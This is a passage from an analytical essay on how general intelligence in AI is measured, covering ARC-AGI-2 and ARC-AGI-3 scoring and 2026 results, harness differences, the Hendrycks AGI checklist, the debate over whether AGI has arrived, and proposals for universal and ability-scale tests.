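The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2 still uses grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, has 135 small games without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. It comes closer to Chollet's formula because it counts how many actions a player takes.

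The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level of a game, the machine's score is

(human actions / machine actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that player took 10 actions and the machine took 20, the machine gets 25 per cent. The foundation planned to stop machines after five times the human number of actions. With that limit, a completed level earns at least 4 per cent, so a machine with an overall score of 0.5 per cent can have completed no more than about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more.

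### How quickly the scores rose

The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the contest winner in December scored 91.25 per cent and that three other teams passed 85 per cent. The contest entries had to run offline, so their scores are not directly comparable with Opus 5's.

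Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The table gives the main results for 2026.

| Month | Model | Test software | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | 100% |

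The March figure is from the foundation's revised report. At the time, the best published score was 0.37 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The December figure comes only from Faisal's news report. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) confirms that the model came out in November, but gives no ARC score.

The two results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write, and Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. Astra's scores with the adapter were all at least 96.7 per cent.

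Most of Astra's failures with the Standard harness therefore probably came from losing track of what it had worked out. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved. OpenAI reported an overall score of 38.3 per cent, nearly five times the official 7.8 per cent. But OpenAI's title refers to a tripling, so these two scores may not cover the same games.

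People don't lose their train of thought after every move, so the adapter seems the fairer comparison with them. But it raises the problem of paper and calculators again, because somebody has to decide which aids belong to the mind under test. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet allows general settings that every customer can use and rules out software made for the benchmark. The foundation had good reason for this rule, because with a harness written for one known game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

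### What a high score shows

People can solve every ARC task partly because the designers remove tasks that people can't solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and that the designers kept only tasks that at least two of them solved. A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100 per cent. Even on the original ARC's secret puzzles, two people scored 97 and 98 per cent separately, and reached 100 only when their results were combined.

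For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public. Astra completed 96 per cent of levels in fewer actions than the median person who finished them, and on average it used about half as many. This is an impressive result for learning from few interactions. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even when machines could finish the games.

Action counts measure only experience within the game, though. Chollet's formula also divides by priors, and nobody has measured how much of each solution Astra already had when it started. Chollet wrote in 2019 that AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. That rule makes it doubtful that a model trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about puzzles and games, should take the test. The human players had priors too, and many had presumably spent years playing video games.

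Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. Opus 5 was the first leading model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in a less familiar way. The Decoder notes that this doesn't show what data Anthropic used, and Astra's later results are much harder to explain by familiarity with a format. Still, keeping a test secret is a more reliable way to stop developers from building in specific answers than from building in the general kind of answer.

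Efficiency also depends on what we count. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for a set of at most 110 games, or at least $171 per game. Chollet mentions energy and computing time as other possible measures, and people may still be far ahead on those.

A high score is even weaker evidence about scope. Chollet speculated that a program able to solve ARC as well as people would have a scope close to ours, since it would start from the same priors. But Astra tracked the games in its own compact notation, a kind of algebra for positions and planned moves, and most people don't play that way. A machine can succeed at human tasks by a different method, and its strengths on other tasks may then be quite different from ours. The foundation doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games are small, with fixed rules and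 definite goals.

### A checklist of human abilities

Researchers can also check whether a machine has each of the main human abilities, rather than test how efficiently it learns. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many colleagues, takes this approach. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used of the layered models of ability that psychologists have built from correlations between test scores.

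| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Much better models have since replaced both, but the profiles are useful because they show gaps a single score would hide. GPT-5 was excellent at mathematics but couldn't store lasting memories of its conversations. In people, this combination is rare and usually caused by a brain injury.

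The total is less useful than the ten separate scores. Adding the points lets strength in one ability make up for a complete lack of another. Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90 points and no ability to store memories would still have a kind of amnesia. If they had multiplied the scores and taken the tenth root, which is another standard way to average, GPT-5 would have got 0. Neither rule is obviously right, since a missing ability matters a great deal for some jobs and not at all for others.

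Chollet warned in 2019 against using psychologists' lists of abilities as a strict template for testing AI. He also argued that such tests should leave out acquired abilities such as reading and writing, because these abilities are closer to skills than to the capacity to learn. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

Another problem is that the list is based on factor analysis, which detects only differences between people, so the list could miss an important ability that everyone has to the same degree. A machine might get 100 points and still lack such an ability, because psychologists never needed to test for it.

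### The claim that AGI is already here

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from philosophy, linguistics and computer science argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current AI systems are generally intelligent. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning. They start from a common definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that we should judge machines by the evidence we accept for people. We judge whether other people understand by their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. By that standard, they say, the best language models have done more than we usually ask of a person.

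Tim Maudlin, a philosopher commenting on the article, objects that this standard works for people because we know they are people. A large enough table of questions and answers could produce intelligent conversation without being intelligent. Chollet similarly argued that skill at chess is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a machine.

Chen and his colleagues could answer that no table of a practical size could handle all the new problems that language models solve. That is a good reply to the literal example, but Maudlin's broader point remains, because how a system produces its answers affects what we should expect it to do next.

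The definition also creates a problem for their replies to critics. They say that requiring an AI to have a body shows anthropocentric bias, and that we would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it spoke to us by radio. Daniel Story, another philosopher, points out that their own definition refers to human tasks. The alien might be intelligent but unable to do many of the things humans can do, so it wouldn't meet the definition.

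Chen and his colleagues disagree with Chollet most sharply about learning. Critics say that children learn concepts from far fewer examples than language models need. Chen and his colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to become one is as good as a master who took one year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so a machine could satisfy their definition and do badly on his.

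### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it is a mistake to look for the point where machines reach human level. They call an intelligence "familiar" if it works like ours and "strange" if its strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. They expect AI to remain strange, combining superhuman abilities with failures that look ridiculous to us.

Image recognition is one example. Engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly will then get it wrong. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns that people don't notice. When they trained programs on altered pictures whose labels looked wrong to people, the programs still classified ordinary pictures quite well. The apparent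 mistakes, judged on a human scale, came partly from an ability that people lack. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and we don't usually take these as proof that we have no general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary. Someone has to divide thinking into types of task, decide how much each type counts and combine the results, and another equally reasonable choice will give a different score. Some rankings hold whatever the weights. In the Hendrycks table, GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it comes out ahead however we weight them. But a comparison between GPT-5 and a person does depend on the weights, because each is better at some things. The checklist hides this by giving no credit for doing better than a well-educated adult, so a model that knows far more facts than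 anyone alive still gets at most 10 points for knowledge.

The correlations between language models' benchmark scores also make a single score more informative than Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on most, an average loses little information when we compare models with one another, though it loses much more when we compare them with people or octopuses.

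### Tests for any possible mind

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed the anytime intelligence test, which they hoped could measure a person, an animal or a machine. It starts from Legg and Hutter's idea of averaging an agent's success over computable environments, with several changes to make the test practical to run.

Legg and Hutter's measure covers infinitely many environments, whereas the test uses a sample. The test ranks environments by Levin's measure, which counts running time as well as program length, so that the tester's computer can work out what happens next. Rewards can be positive or negative and balance out, so the expected score of an agent that acts at random is 0. The agent's actions must also continue to affect its rewards. This excludes traps like the one Leike and Hutter used against AIXI, where one wrong move ended all future rewards.

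The test begins with very simple environments and short sessions. The environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly. The sessions also get longer, so the test can suit both a fast program and a slow animal. The tester can stop at any time and still have a score, which becomes more reliable the longer the test runs.

José Hernández-Orallo, David Dowe and María Victoria Hernández-Lloreda later set out a wider programme called universal psychometrics. It treats every person, animal and program as a kind of machine, and defines task difficulty mathematically instead of by how many people fail. Universal psychometrics allows for many separate abilities, so Chollet's criticism that it measures all intelligence on one absolute scale fits Legg and Hutter's measure better.

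Researchers have found these tests hard to use. The choice of reference machine still affects which environments count as simple. A rat needs food as a reward and a child needs something else, so the tester has to adapt each environment without making it easier for one of them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues compared people with the Q-learning algorithm and concluded that random generators rarely produce the kinds of world where intelligence matters most. One proposed remedy is to fill the worlds with other agents that did well in earlier rounds, but the result then depends on which agents are included.

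Chollet's worry about generated puzzles applies here too. Any generator people can use in practice is much too limited to produce every computable environment, so a developer could study it and exploit its patterns. This would not be a problem with a generator that could produce any computable environment, because a program that handled everything it produced would be a universal learner.

### Whether the human frame is necessary

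Chollet calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary. He argues that we can compare two systems' intelligence only if they can learn the same tasks, reach the same level of skill and start from similar priors. Otherwise one might look less efficient just because it knew less at the start. We also have the best idea of what success looks like on human tasks.

This is a strong argument for a shared frame, but two machines could share a frame that has nothing to do with people. In the experiment with 20 lamps and a bell, for instance, the tester knows the rule, can check every answer and can count how many examples each learner needs. The human frame is necessary only when one of the learners is human or when the tester wants to know how useful a machine will be to people.

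Chollet acknowledges a drawback of measuring intelligence on a human scale. People have been slow to see intelligence in anything that doesn't behave like them. Octopus camouflage, for example, is complex and adaptable, but we don't think of it as intelligent. A test that drops every task people fail can miss intelligence in the same way. A machine that learned the lamp task after 30 examples would get no credit for it on ARC. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a dolphin could just as unfairly rate humans lower for our poor skills in the sea.

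A more recent approach still relies on human judgement but doesn't cap its scales at human performance. In 2025 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues described 18 scales for rating what a task demands, such as attention, quantitative reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of particular subjects. Each scale starts at 0 and has written descriptions of its levels. A language model used these descriptions to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. The researchers could then estimate an AI system's ability on each scale by finding the level at which it gets about half the questions right.

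Suppose a system has an ability of 4 for quantitative reasoning and 2 for understanding other minds. It will probably succeed on a question that demands 3 and 1, and fail on one that demands 3 and 4, even if both come from the same benchmark. Zhou and his colleagues used these scores to predict quite accurately which new questions a system would answer correctly. Adding another system to the comparison doesn't change the other systems' scores, as it can with a g factor. A system can also score above any human.

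But people still wrote the 18 scales and chose the benchmarks that the questions came from. If a machine had an ability nobody had thought to describe, the ability would show up only as success or failure that the scales couldn't predict.
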